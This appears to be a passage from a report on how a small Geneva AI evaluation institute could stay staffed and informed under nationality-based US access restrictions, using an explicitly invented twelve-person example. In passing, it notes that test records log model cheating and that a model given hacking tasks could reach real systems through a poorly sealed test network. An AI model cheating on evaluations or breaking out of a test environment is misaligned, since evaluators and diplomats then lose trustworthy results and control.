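The June order applied by nationality, not location, so moving to California would not have protected a Swiss or Kenyan engineer. Under its wording, an American in Geneva could have kept using the models, but Anthropic switched them off for everyone. SC Media UK reports that the AI company Legion sued because its developers in Canada lost access.

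Next time, an AI company may be better prepared to sort its users by nationality. The law firm Greenberg Traurig warned in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* that developers and their customers may need controls to do this. If an evaluator had engineers from five countries, only its American engineers might be able to run a test. AISI could have the same problem, since it hires people of almost all nationalities for technical jobs. Hiring only Americans would make an institute look less neutral, and employment law may forbid it.

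The University of Surrey's analysis recommends that governments negotiate access guarantees with each other rather than rely on commercial contracts. A small institute in Geneva has little to offer the US government, but Switzerland could ask for a guarantee that covers evaluators on its territory, although the United States could still withdraw it.

Open-weight models are a more dependable fallback, because nobody can switch off copies already downloaded. They may not match the most capable closed models, so testing only open-weight models would give diplomats incomplete information. An institute should also keep full records of its tests on closed models, in case it cannot repeat them.

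### An invented institute of twelve people

The institute in this example is invented, including its staff numbers and costs. It has twelve people and wants to test models, analyse data, study policy, brief diplomatic missions and organise confidential talks.

| Work | People | What needs physical presence | What can happen remotely | Base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model testing | 4 | Reviews inside a company | Tests of public and open-weight models | Two near San Francisco, two in Lausanne |
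| Data analysis | 2 | Almost nothing | Estimates of computing power, trends and error ranges | Anywhere in Europe |
| Policy research | 2 | Interviews with officials who won't talk by phone | Reading and writing | Anywhere in Europe, with trips to capitals |
| Mission briefings | 2 | First meetings, and days when delegates negotiate | Updates for delegates who know the briefers | Geneva |
| Confidential talks | 1 | The talks themselves | Invitations and travel arrangements | Geneva |
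| Management | 1 | Little | Most of it | Geneva |

Lausanne is a short train ride from Geneva and has an engineering school to recruit from. Analysts can work from home, but the testers there need a secure office because a model given hacking tasks could reach real systems if the test network is badly sealed. In October 2026 the AI Security Institute published an update on how it had tightened security for its own evaluations and what work remained.

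Participants in the confidential talks need to meet in person, but not always in the same city. If Geneva did not suit the Chinese or American guests, the organiser could hold the meeting in Singapore. Participants would leave their phones outside and would not discuss sensitive points on video calls, which a government might intercept.

Time zones are an easily underestimated problem for divided sites. San Francisco is nine hours behind Geneva for most of the year. If a delegate in Geneva asks about a test at 10 a.m., the testers in California are asleep. When they start work at 9 a.m., it is 6 p.m. in Geneva and the day's session has probably ended. This is the main reason to keep two testers in Europe, provided that they know their colleagues' results well enough to answer.

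The briefers stay up to date in five ways:

1. Testers write a one-page record of every result, with the model's version, the date, the number of attempts, any cheating and anything a company removed. Each record expires after four months.
2. A tester reads every briefing note before a diplomat does. If the two disagree about a sentence, the briefer leaves it out.
3. Everyone joins a weekly call at 5 p.m. in Geneva, which is 8 a.m. in San Francisco. Briefers bring the questions that delegates asked, and testers say which ones they could answer with a new test.
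4. The briefers keep a list of which missions received which note, so that they can send a correction to the right people.
5. Twice a year the two briefers visit San Francisco, and twice a year the two testers there attend briefings in Geneva. At $4,000 a trip, these eight trips cost $32,000 a year, much less than another member of staff.

A simple calculation shows why the call should be weekly. Suppose important new results arrive at random, on average every m weeks, and the briefers catch up every T weeks. If briefings are evenly spread, the share that miss at least one new result is

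share out of date = 1 − (1 − e^(−T/m)) / (T/m)

With a new result every three weeks on average, a call every four weeks would leave about 45% of briefings out of date. A weekly call would cut that to about 15%, and an immediate message about urgent results would cut it further.

Some information should not pass between the offices. The testers in San Francisco may learn things inside a company that their agreement forbids them to share, even with colleagues. The organiser of the confidential talks will hear things that a company would like to know. The institute therefore keeps both kinds of information out of the shared records, and the briefers work only from material that a diplomat could see. As a result, they will sometimes have to tell a delegate that they don't know the answer to a question, even when a colleague does.

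Twelve people may be too few for so many places. If one of the two testers near San Francisco resigned, the other would be alone in the office, with nobody to check their work. It would probably be better to start with all four testers in Lausanne and rely on METR for findings from inside the companies, because a company might never invite in a small, unknown institute. The institute could open the second office once a company had agreed to give its testers access.

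Suppose the second office exists, its two testers are an American and a Canadian, and a new order like June's arrives on the Monday of a negotiation. The Canadian loses access that day. The American may be able to continue if the company can check nationalities, but otherwise loses access too. The Lausanne team switches to open-weight models, and the briefers tell every mission on their list when the institute last tested the restricted model and whether anyone there can still repeat the test.
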